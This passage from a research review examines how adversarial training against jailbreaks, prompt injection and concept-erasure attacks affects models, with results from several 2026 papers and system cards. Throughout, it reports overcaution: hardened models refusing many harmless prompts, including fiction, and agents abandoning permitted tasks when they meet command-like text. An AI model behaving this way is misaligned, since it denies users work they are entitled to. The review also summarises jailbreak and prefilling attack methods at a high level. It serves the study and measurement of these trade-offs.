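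Fixed targets alone may not explain such an extreme shift. In a separate test, the researchers trained Llama with ordinary SFT on one fixed refusal for each request. After one round, the model's own typical refusals had risen by 0.6 nats per token and generic ones had fallen by 0.5. These changes were in the same direction as DAT's, but DAT had lowered Llama's generic refusals by 9.6. The away loss, which can fall without limit, is a plausible cause of the difference, although DAT differs from this SFT in other ways.

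DAT and ASD also behave differently once an answer has started badly. Template training evaluates the model only along the example answers in its data, so it gives little guidance on how to continue from any other text. Under prefilling attacks, which supply the start of an answer, the DAT version of Qwen stopped giving direct refusals and often produced broken text, such as one word repeated endlessly. The ASD version refused or changed course more often. On Llama, however, DAT gave more explicit refusals than ASD in some of the same tests.

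### One sentence for 112 safe prompts

The stock refusal did spread to harmless requests. On XSTest, the DAT version of Qwen flatly refused 112 of the 250 safe prompts, each time with "Sorry, I can't do that." The original model flatly refused only three. Taken together, the hardened model's 250 answers would look far more alike than the original's, because nearly half were the same sentence.

This means the model answers a narrower range of requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took only one answer per prompt and did not compare the helpful ones, so their results don't show whether the answers to the remaining prompts also became more similar.

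The ASD version of Qwen gave one flat refusal and 169 indirect ones, and it answered fewer safe prompts than the DAT version. Some of the indirect refusals contained useful help. For example, when asked how to terminate a Python process, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. A model can therefore vary its refusals more while answering a narrower range of requests.

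ASD refused more often than DAT in eight of XSTest's ten categories. The gap was widest for words with double meanings (68% against 20%), violent-sounding acts on acceptable targets (80% against 36%) and figures of speech (64% against 28%). This suggests the ASD model reacted to words such as "kill" without adjusting enough for context.

### What happens without the retain term

ASD has its own retain term, called a benign anchor. The student answers an ordinary prompt, and the training keeps its next-token probabilities close to the teacher's for the same prompt. To test the anchor, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B using ASD and using SFT on fixed refusals, each with and without the anchor.

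| Training of Llama-3-8B | Rounds | Worst-case attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0 | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| ASD with anchor | 1 | 98% | 75.6% | 63.9% |
| ASD without anchor | 1 | 1% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| SFT with anchor | 1 | 51% | 40.4% | 63.9% |
| SFT with anchor | 3 | 2% | 3.6% | 63.5% |
| SFT without anchor | 1 | 4% | 1.2% | 63.5% |

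Without the anchor, ASD produced a model that refused all 250 safe prompts but still scored within a point of the original on MMLU. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge would have concluded that the hardening had done almost no harm.

The anchor preserved most of the safe answers after one round of ASD, but the model was still vulnerable on nearly every harmful behaviour. Later rounds made ASD models more robust but less likely to answer safe prompts. In the main Qwen run, worst-case attack success fell from 90% after the first round to 14% after the fifth, while the share of safe prompts answered fell from 70% to 31%. That share did not fall steadily, as it was 26% after the third round and 34% after the fourth. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these changes.

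In principle, the ASD anchor should preserve more variety than the SFT anchor in this experiment. The SFT anchor trains the model on the single answer that the teacher produces by always picking the most likely token, which favours one answer per prompt, whereas the ASD anchor uses randomly sampled answers and compares whole distributions.

ASD's anchor may still penalize lost alternatives less than DAT's retain term does, because it measures KL divergence in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has four ways to open a story, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and hardening cuts the last one to 0.1% and shares the rest among the others in proportion. The penalty is about 0.37 nats with KL(old ‖ new), as in DAT, but only 0.10 with KL(new ‖ old), as in ASD. ASD's penalty is smaller because it weights each opening by its new probability, which is tiny for the one that has almost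 disappeared. It is an open question whether this has any visible effect on stories.

### Training harder on the worst failures

In other experiments too, performance on harmless prompts fell by widely varying amounts, depending on the model and on small changes in method. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, which gives more weight to the attacks that the model handles worst. Ordinary adversarial training averages the loss over a batch of attacks, while WARDEN weights each attack in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the hardest cases. If four attacks have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3 and τ is 1, the hardest one gets 71% of the weight instead of 25%.

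The researchers added WARDEN to several existing methods and tested the resulting models on 40 harmful behaviours and 40 simple harmless requests. The table shows four of the comparisons, each giving the result for the existing method alone and then with WARDEN. "Preference" is a form of continuous adversarial training that uses no separate set of ordinary prompts.

| Model and method | Average attack success | Harmless requests | MMLU |
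|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, continuous | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% | 64.2% → 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% | 63.5% → 63.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, preference | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% | 58.2% → 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B, preference | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% | 51.5% → 52.4% |

The same method halved Zephyr's score on harmless requests and barely lowered Mistral's. Another variant of WARDEN, which sets τ differently, kept Llama's score on harmless requests at 100% but reduced attack success only from 6.3% to 4.5%. The test has only 40 harmless requests, but a fall from 39 to 19 is too large to dismiss as noise.

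Latent methods show a similar pattern. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, compared five adversarial training methods on three models. The over-refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 10% to 20–38% for Llama-3-8B and from 5.6% to 12–22% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 1.2% to 3.3–4.7% for Mistral-7B. Average scores on three academic tests fell by at most about five points. The training data included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts, so over-refusal might be worse on less familiar kinds of request.

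### Agents that stop doing their work

Adversarial training can also make a model complete less useful work in settings where it should never refuse. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The user's request is harmless, so the agent should ignore the hidden instructions and finish the task. Abandoning the task would also stop the attack, but the user wouldn't get the work they asked for.

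He et al. hardened two models against attacks from two automated attackers, then gave them 97 tasks with no attack present. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of the tasks before hardening and between 49.5% and 60.8% afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%. They suggest that the agents learned to refuse or abandon a task whenever harmless material contained text that looked like a command.

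In all four comparisons, SFT on recorded solutions reduced task completion more than reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts did. Training against a wider range of attack strategies made the drop smaller for Llama with both methods and for Qwen with SFT. Qwen with reinforcement learning completed 59.8% of tasks, slightly below the 60.8% it reached with one of the two original attackers. Another method, which also gives feedback on individual tokens, avoided the drop when trained against the wider range of attacks. Qwen completed 65.0% of tasks and Llama 41.2%, but these are gains of only three tasks and one task over the original models, too small to treat as improvements.

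Training on a model's own outputs does not always protect its usefulness. ASD also trains this way, but its Qwen model refused more safe prompts than the DAT version did. Task completion measures usefulness rather than variety, since an agent could complete every task while always taking the same route.

### Utility tests that miss lost variety

Papers on hardening often base the claim that a method preserves "utility" on tests that a model could pass while giving everyone nearly the same answer.

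| Test | What it scores | How lost variety escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and ARC | Choosing the right option | Each question has one right answer |
| GSM8K | The final number in a mathematics problem | One method of solution is enough |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Whether the model answers or refuses | No one compares the helpful answers with each other |
| AlpacaEval | Whether a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's | The judge sees each answer separately |
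| AgentDojo, used in PIPETTE | Whether the agent completes the task | One successful route is enough |

AlpacaEval comes closest to testing open-ended writing. The hardened models that Chen and colleagues tested did fairly well on it, winning between 46% and 49% of comparisons, against 50% for the original models. But a judge who sees one answer at a time can prefer a model whose answers have become more alike, as happened with the finished Olmo 3 models' stories.

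Some of these papers report measures of diversity, but usually for the attacks. Hu and colleagues measured how similar their generated requests were to one another, and He and colleagues tracked how many different strategies their automated attacker found. Chen and colleagues sampled a model's outputs and grouped them by meaning, but only while their attack was altering the model's activations. More varied attacks seem to produce more robust models, but these measures don't show whether those models' ordinary answers are varied.

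Researchers could make a first measurement with existing hardened models. Hu and colleagues have published theirs, and the original Llama and Qwen versions are also public, so researchers could sample stories repeatedly from both models in each pair and compare them. They would need to train only the control model, either from scratch or from the public originals, with the same amount of extra training but no attacks.

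## Do hardened models refuse fiction and other harmless requests?

Some hardened models refuse harmless requests. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues found that their hardened model answered only 2 of 25 safe questions about violence in games, films and sport, although it refused none of 100 ordinary instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic report that their recent commercial models refuse very few harmless requests, but their published rates cover sensitive subjects in general, not fiction in particular.

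### Why fiction is exposed

Many jailbreaks put a harmful request inside a story or ask the model to play a character. In a 2023 study that the CHASE paper cites, Yi Liu and colleagues found that 98% of jailbreak prompts from real users relied on pretence, and 90% on role-play. Developers who harden a model against realistic attacks will therefore train it on many stories and role-play requests that it should refuse.

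What the model learns from this depends on the other training examples. Suppose a developer trains it on plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised as fiction, and plain harmless requests.

| | Plain request | Request framed as fiction or role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuse | refuse |
| Harmless | answer | few or no examples |

A model could fit these examples by refusing only harmful requests, or by refusing all fictional ones as well. The two rules differ only on harmless fiction, where the data do little to correct the model. The broader rule may also be easier to learn, because a good jailbreak hides the harm but not the fictional framing.

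### How CHASE trains its defender

Markasserithodi and colleagues trained two models against each other. The attacker, the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4, rewrote harmful requests, and the defender was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model. The researchers showed the attacker no existing jailbreaks and rewarded it with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for how specific and convincing the harmful answer was and one for how well that answer served the original request. A rewrite therefore earned almost nothing if the defender refused or if the request had become harmless. According to the paper, the attacker settled on fictional framings because they earned the most reward, but the paper doesn't report how many rewrites used them.

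The defender then went through two stages of training:

1. Reinforcement learning used about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had worked. Complying earned 0 and refusing earned between 0.55 and 1, with more for a well-explained refusal. This stage included no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have lost nothing. The share of rewrites that the defender refused rose from 0% to 48%.
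2. SFT made these refusals consistent. It used equal numbers of refusals of rewrites, refusals of plain harmful requests, and helpful answers to instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. That makes two refusals for every helpful answer, although the paper also describes the ratio as 1:1.

These data largely match the table above. Alpaca includes some requests for stories and poems, but presumably few that combine fiction with alarming words.

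The researchers left harmless prompts out of the first stage because the original model already answered them well. They also froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, which they expected to preserve helpfulness. But the added weights affect every answer, including answers to harmless prompts.

### What the defender refuses

CHASE made the defender considerably harder to jailbreak. The researchers measured this with the StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and otherwise (c + s − 2)/8, where c and s are ratings from 1 to 5 of how convincing and how specific the harmful answer is. The average score across five kinds of attack not used in the defender's training fell from 0.479 to 0.272. The improvement was largest for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation (0.509 to 0.128 on one benchmark). It was much smaller for PAIR, in which another model rewrites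 the request after each refusal (0.705 to 0.565).

The table shows how often the hardened model answered the safe prompts in XSTest, by type.

| Type of safe prompt (25 of each) | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with double meanings | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against real groups | 44% |
| Real discrimination against nonsensical groups | 40% |
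| Violent-sounding acts on acceptable targets | 28% |
| Figures of speech | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Violence in games, films or sport | 8% |
| All 250 | 44.4% |

Each type has 25 prompts, so the 8% represents two answers. The true rate for prompts of that kind could plausibly be from 2% to 25%, so the ranking of the lowest few types is unreliable. The gap between public figures (24 of 25 answered) and fictional characters (4 of 25) is far too large to be due to chance. But part of that gap may have existed before the hardening, since GPT-4 refused 52% of the same questions about fictional characters.

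The paper gives no XSTest results for the original Llama model. Al Hasan and Biswas report an over-refusal rate of 3.78% for that model, which suggests they divided 17 refusals by all 450 prompts in the test. In that case, the model refused 6.8% of the 250 safe prompts and answered about 93%. Hu and colleagues' baseline for the closely related Llama-3-8B was much lower, at 66% of safe prompts answered. The CHASE defender answered 44.4%, which is well below either baseline and close to the scores of the adversarially trained Llama models in the previous section.

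The defender refused none of the 100 ordinary instructions, but these came from Alpaca, the same dataset that supplied all the helpful training examples. The result shows that the defender still answers the kind of request it was trained on, and is weaker evidence that it answers other harmless requests.

The defender's answers also got worse. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that a judge model scores out of 10, it scored 5.50, compared with 7.42 for the original model. Most of the drop was in mathematics, science and the humanities, while scores for coding and extracting information from text fell relatively little.

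### Is the cost the source of the strength?

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals of fiction by arguing that role-play and fiction dominate real jailbreaks, so learning to refuse these framings is what makes a model robust. They also cite Röttger and colleagues' case for refusing some fictional requests.

That case covers only requests whose answers could be dangerous outside the story. It doesn't justify refusing to explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft.

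Fiction accounts for a minority of the safe prompts that the defender refuses. The paper groups four types of prompt as "fictional / scenario / roleplay", but the group includes prompts that aren't fiction, such as those about gutting a fish or those that use figures of speech. Only the questions about fictional characters and about games, films or sport clearly belong there, and they make up 44 of the 139 safe prompts that the defender failed to answer. Many of the other 95 use alarming words in innocent senses. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' models, which were hardened in a different way, also refused many prompts of that kind, so this seems to be a broader side effect of hardening.

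Handwritten role-play jailbreaks still succeeded against the defender 27.8% of the time, even though it refused nearly every safe question about games and films. Without a figure for the original model, it is unclear how much protection these refusals provided. The drop in MT-Bench scores is also hard to attribute to resisting role-play, since it was mostly in other subjects.

The defence also relies on the share of jailbreaks that use fiction, but the effect on users depends on the share of fictional requests that are jailbreaks, which could be tiny. If one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, 90% of jailbreaks used role-play, and 5% of harmless requests involved fiction, a million requests would include 900 role-play jailbreaks and about 50,000 harmless fictional requests. A model that refused every request framed as fiction would turn away about 55 harmless requests for every jailbreak it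 stopped.

The researchers trained a second defender that could have tested their explanation. It went through the same two stages, but learned from PAIR's attacks instead of the CHASE attacker's rewrites. It resisted PAIR much better than the CHASE defender did, but resisted most other attacks less well. It reduced the StrongREJECT score by an average of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the CHASE defender. If it also refused harmless fiction less often, that would suggest that the CHASE rewrites had taught the first defender to distrust the framing, but the paper reports only attack results for the second defender.

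A more direct test would add harmless fiction to the SFT data and train again. If the model remained robust, the refusals would have come from a gap in the data and would not have been what made it robust. The result also comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model. Two further rounds of training lowered its StrongREJECT score to 0.115, but the paper reports XSTest only after the first round, so the final model could refuse more harmless requests than the reported score shows.

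### What a correlation across models can show

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Hardening a model could still make it refuse more harmless requests, because a correlation across models can hide a trade-off within each one.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, before hardening | 2% | 6% |
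| Developer A, after hardening | 6% | 2% |
| Developer B, before hardening | 6% | 10% |
| Developer B, after hardening | 10% | 6% |

Each developer accepts one more point of over-refusal for every point of harmful compliance it removes. But the correlation across the four models is exactly zero, because B's models are worse than A's on both measures. Differences in skill and data between the developers hide the trade-off within each developer's models. The same could happen in the audit, where models from the same family tended to behave alike and families differed widely.

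The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Airavata-7B, which refused benign prompts almost four times as often as any other model. Without Airavata, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.38, meaning that models that refuse more benign prompts have a moderate tendency to comply less with harmful ones. With so few models, even that could be chance. Measurement error may also hide part of the relationship, because random errors pull a correlation towards zero. Two judge models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal rates (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356).

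Successive releases from one developer make a somewhat better comparison, though they still differ in many ways besides safety training. These are the audit's OR-Bench figures for two model families.

| Release | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |

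Between Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, harmful answers nearly disappeared and over-refusal more than tripled, as expected if safety trades off against helpfulness. Qwen-2.5 then reversed the rise in over-refusal without giving more harmful answers. Llama 3.1 cut over-refusal by two-thirds, and its change in harmful compliance was well within the margin of error. Developers can apparently recover much of the lost helpfulness in a later release. The audit used no jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the later models also stayed resistant to them.

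### Refusals in leading commercial models

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain one comparison in which the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for several models with and without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its chat site, claude.ai. The tests used harmful and harmless prompts in 16 sensitive policy areas and seven languages. Each cell gives the rate without those instructions, then the rate on claude.ai.

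| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

All four models show a small trade-off, with harmful answers falling by two to five percentage points and refusals of harmless requests rising by less than one. Anthropic grades strictly, so some answers counted as harmful discouraged the act but gave too much practical detail. Each harmful prompt was a single request rather than part of a sustained attempt to break the model.

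OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, after adversarial training, Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless caveats. The jailbreaks included some from automated attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training, and OpenAI tested them on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in public use. This is the best evidence that a leading developer can make a model more robust and more willing to help at the same time. But Astra is also more capable than Sol and differs from it throughout its training, so other improvements may have offset a cost of the robustness training.

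Other releases refused more harmless requests than their predecessors. For example, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

None of these figures covers fiction separately. The Fable 5.1 card lists capability tests in coding, science, healthcare and professional work, but none in creative writing. It does report that Anthropic's reviewers found Fable 5.1 slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist persona when the request was presented as an academic or historical exercise. They had seen a similar weakness in Opus 5 when requests were framed as fiction or role-play. Anthropic's models therefore don't seem to have learned to distrust all fiction, and further hardening would still have to address jailbreaks that use it.

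A model's own refusal rate can also miss most of the refusals users encounter, because companies place separate filters around the model. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users could still get an answer, though not from Fable 5.

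OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledged that this inconveniences harmless users and let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Companies can loosen such filters later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85%. The company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker.

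## Do hardened image generators lose range?

Hardening an image generator can make its harmless pictures worse, and some of the most robust versions are among the worst affected. Picture quality can drop, and the generator can follow prompts less closely and draw subjects related to the blocked one less well. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether hardening also makes a generator's pictures for a single prompt more alike.

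### Erasing a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. At each step, a network called the denoiser predicts the remaining noise, guided by vectors that a text encoder computes from the prompt. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same prompt. The model cannot decline a request in words. Developers who want to block nudity, for example, can filter prompts and pictures, or they can train the model to stop drawing it, a method called concept erasure. Nearly all the experiments described here used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022.

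One common method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reverses the effect of an unwanted prompt. If the denoiser predicts u without a prompt and c with the prompt "nudity", ESD trains it to predict u − η(c − u) for "nudity" instead, where η sets the strength of the reversal. With η = 1, a value that was 2 without the prompt and 3 with it gets a new target of 1.

Image generators often draw an erased concept again when an attacker alters the prompt. These altered prompts are the jailbreaks in this field, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts for which the model draws the erased concept.

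### What FID can and cannot show

Most papers on concept erasure judge the harmless pictures by their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into a vector. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the two sets and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, which describe how the vectors spread out, then

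FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose real pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. A generator with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has lost two-thirds of the spread, and its FID is 4. A second generator with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has kept all the spread, but its pictures are off in the same direction, and its FID is also 4. FID therefore reacts to lost variety but, as *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) points out, cannot distinguish it from lost quality.

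FID is also a poor measure of variety within one prompt, because researchers usually compute it from thousands of prompts with one picture each. A generator that always produced the same picture for a given prompt could score as well as one that produced a new picture every time.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposes two separate scores for image generators. Precision measures the quality of the generated pictures, and recall measures how much of the range of real pictures the generator covers. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), Naeem, Oh and colleagues found that later versions of these scores were still unreliable and proposed density and coverage as replacements. Few papers on concept erasure report any of these four scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists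 the usual tests as the rate of successful erasure, FID and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

### Adversarial training and the retain set

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added adversarial training to ESD, a method for erasing concepts from image generators, to make it resist altered prompts that bring nudity back. Attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary pictures got much worse (*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*).

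The paper's remedy, AdvUnlearn, adds a retain set of 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of [object]". A language model first removed any prompts related to the erased concept. During training, a penalty keeps the denoiser's predictions for the retained prompts close to the original model's, much as retain terms do in language models. The table shows the results for erasing nudity.

| Version | Part trained | Retain set | Attack success | FID |
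|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | no | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | denoiser | no | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | denoiser | no | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | denoiser | yes | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | no | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | yes | 21.1% | 19.34 |

When the researchers trained the denoiser, using the retain set reversed about 80% of the rise in FID from adversarial training. But attack success, which adversarial training had cut by 30 percentage points, rose again by 21. Training the text encoder instead made the model much more robust at about the same FID. The retain set was essential there too, since applying ESD to the text encoder without it raised FID to 59.10.

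Other concepts were easier to erase. For Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against AdvUnlearn, compared with 36% against ESD, and AdvUnlearn's FID of 16.96 was almost the same as the original model's.

Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, found the same inverse relation with RACE, a form of adversarial training that uses less compute and searches for attacks at a single denoising step. RACE has no retain set. They tried one variant that penalises changes to the model's weights and another that also erases three words related to nudity.

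| Version, with nudity erased | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80% | 18.88 |
| RACE with weight penalty | 62% | 24.42 |
| RACE | 47% | 25.16 |
| RACE with related words | 46% | 30.97 |

Each version that was harder to attack also had a worse FID. RACE also damaged pictures of other objects. After ESD erased parachutes, an image classifier recognised the objects in 57% of pictures of other things, compared with 41% after RACE. The figures were 45% and 35% when golf balls were erased, and 57% and 53% when churches were erased. Kim and colleagues suggest this happens because RACE erases a whole neighbourhood of vectors around the target, which may include parts of other concepts.

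### A fully robust model that cannot draw

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents S-GRACE, a method that trains the text encoder to erase a concept. A preservation term limits changes to how the model handles 16 harmless prompts, which GPT-4 chose to cover things that often appear with the erased concept but are unrelated to it. Another term steers the erased concept towards something similar but harmless, rather than letting it shift arbitrarily.

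| Version, with nudity erased | Attack success | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 31.34 | 14.05 |
| S-GRACE | 12.7% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| without the preservation term | 0% | 16.70 | 87.27 |
| without the steering term | 0% | 16.04 | 91.12 |

Removing either term made the model completely resistant to this attack, but only because it could no longer generate coherent images of anything. The preservation term alone was not enough to keep the model usable.

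FID scores from different papers are not comparable, partly because the papers use different numbers of images. For nudity, Kim and colleagues reported an FID of 25.16 for RACE, while Yin and colleagues reported 16.05. In Yin and colleagues' measurements, robustness no longer worsened FID much, as AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE both scored about 15.0, only one point worse than the original model.

### Damage that FID misses

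More detailed tests showed larger losses. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used TIFA, a benchmark with about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions about the resulting pictures. A model that can read images answers these questions, checking, for example, whether a picture has the right number of vases in the right colours. The table gives attack success averaged over four attacks and a set of plain unsafe prompts.

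| Version | Attack success | FID | TIFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.6% | 17.23 | 76.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 63.1 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 71.6 |
| DES with spread term | 1.1% | 15.74 | 74.5 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 75.4 |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 33.40 | 60.1 |

DES, an erasure method that retrains the text encoder, had a better FID than the original model but followed prompts less accurately. The researchers traced the lower accuracy to the prompt vectors moving closer together. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and measured their spread as the average squared distance from their mean. This is almost the same as mean pairwise embedding distance, but applied to prompts instead of outputs.

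DES kept 80% of the original spread, and AdvUnlearn kept 72%. Within DES, the types of prompt that lost the most spread also tended to lose the most accuracy. Food prompts kept 68% of their spread, and their TIFA score fell from 84.1 to 71.1. Of the evidence in these studies, this comes closest to showing a loss of range, because the encoder represents different requests as more alike.

Yousaf and colleagues then added a penalty that applies whenever the spread falls below the original model's. This recovered about 60% of the TIFA score that DES had lost, with almost no change in attack success. That result is better evidence than the correlation alone that the contraction causes errors. SAGE, their full method, also preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts and came within a point of the original score, so a robust generator need not lose much accuracy. SafeCLIP was both inaccurate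 and easy to attack, so losing accuracy does not guarantee robustness either.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 17 erased versions of Stable Diffusion. One of them, AdvUnlearn, had an FID only 0.6 points worse than the original's, but its score for giving objects the right colours fell by 52%. The loss was larger on prompts close to the erased concept. The researchers made nudity prompts harmless, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", and AdvUnlearn's prompt-matching score on these fell by 64%. Another version, ACE, removed nudity for 99.5% of the original prompts, and its prompt-matching score fell by only 15% on the rewritten ones, but this test did not include attacks.

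### Protecting nearby concepts

The usual test prompts come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and most have little to do with the erased concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that such tests leave out closely related concepts, which erasure methods often damage. For example, a model that can no longer draw Barack Obama may also draw Will Smith poorly. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier methods have not solved the problem of preserving these related concepts.

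Their own method pushes the erased concept away from its old representation while keeping it fairly close to a general one, such as "person". It preserves other celebrities and artistic styles better than earlier methods do at similar levels of erasure, but it is not especially robust to attacks. With nudity erased, one strong attack still succeeded 83% of the time, against 8% for STEREO, which was designed to resist attacks. But STEREO's pictures for ordinary COCO captions were almost 100 times as far from the original model's as their method's were.

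Hardening methods also differ widely in how much they change a model's ordinary pictures. Under a different attack, STEREO and another method, DUO, both kept attack success below 5%, but DUO changed the ordinary pictures only about a twentieth as much as STEREO did.

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, report that their method, PARSE, is robust and preserves other concepts well. PARSE searches the model's vocabulary for words that steer the denoiser nearly the same way as the target concept does, and treats the remaining words as concepts to keep. Before deleting the target's directions, it removes any part they share with the concepts to keep.

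Suppose the vector for "garbage truck" is 0.8 times a "truck" direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular "garbage" direction. Deleting the whole vector would leave only 36% of the truck component in a picture of a tow truck. PARSE would delete only the garbage direction, which would leave the tow truck unchanged and turn a requested garbage truck into an ordinary truck.

In PARSE's tests, erasing garbage trucks with several earlier methods left the model unable to draw a tow truck, while erasing them with PARSE did not. After PARSE erased nudity, three attacks succeeded between 2.7% and 5.4% of the time, and FID was 14.24, compared with 14.23 for the original model. The tests also covered a large set of nearby concepts, though not with detailed questions like TIFA's. PARSE and SAGE are the best evidence that carefully preserving other concepts can prevent most of the measured loss.

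### Several pictures from one prompt

None of these results shows how much a hardened generator's pictures vary for a single prompt. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closer than most by reporting precision and recall, but its method, EraseDiff, does not use adversarial training. Komaei Koma and colleagues saw repetitive backgrounds, such as brick walls, in pictures from two heavily damaged models, SalUn and Scissorhands, but they judged this by eye. Those models were not adversarially trained either.

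*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, to compare an edited model's pictures with the original's. Researchers could also use LPIPS to measure a single model's variety, by comparing pictures it draws from the same prompt with different starting noise. Much of this variety might survive AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, because they change only the text encoder and leave the denoiser unchanged.

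Any such test would need the original model as a baseline, because generators can be repetitive without any concept erasure. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows that two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, draw very similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. Choosing the starting noise to make the pictures differ restored much of the variety without retraining.

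### How far the results apply to language models

Damage to neighbouring concepts closely resembles over-refusal in language models, where hardened models often refuse harmless questions that contain words such as "kill". Preservation terms matter in both fields. S-GRACE without its preservation term resembles the Llama model that Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained without a benign anchor, which resisted nearly every attack but also refused every safe prompt.

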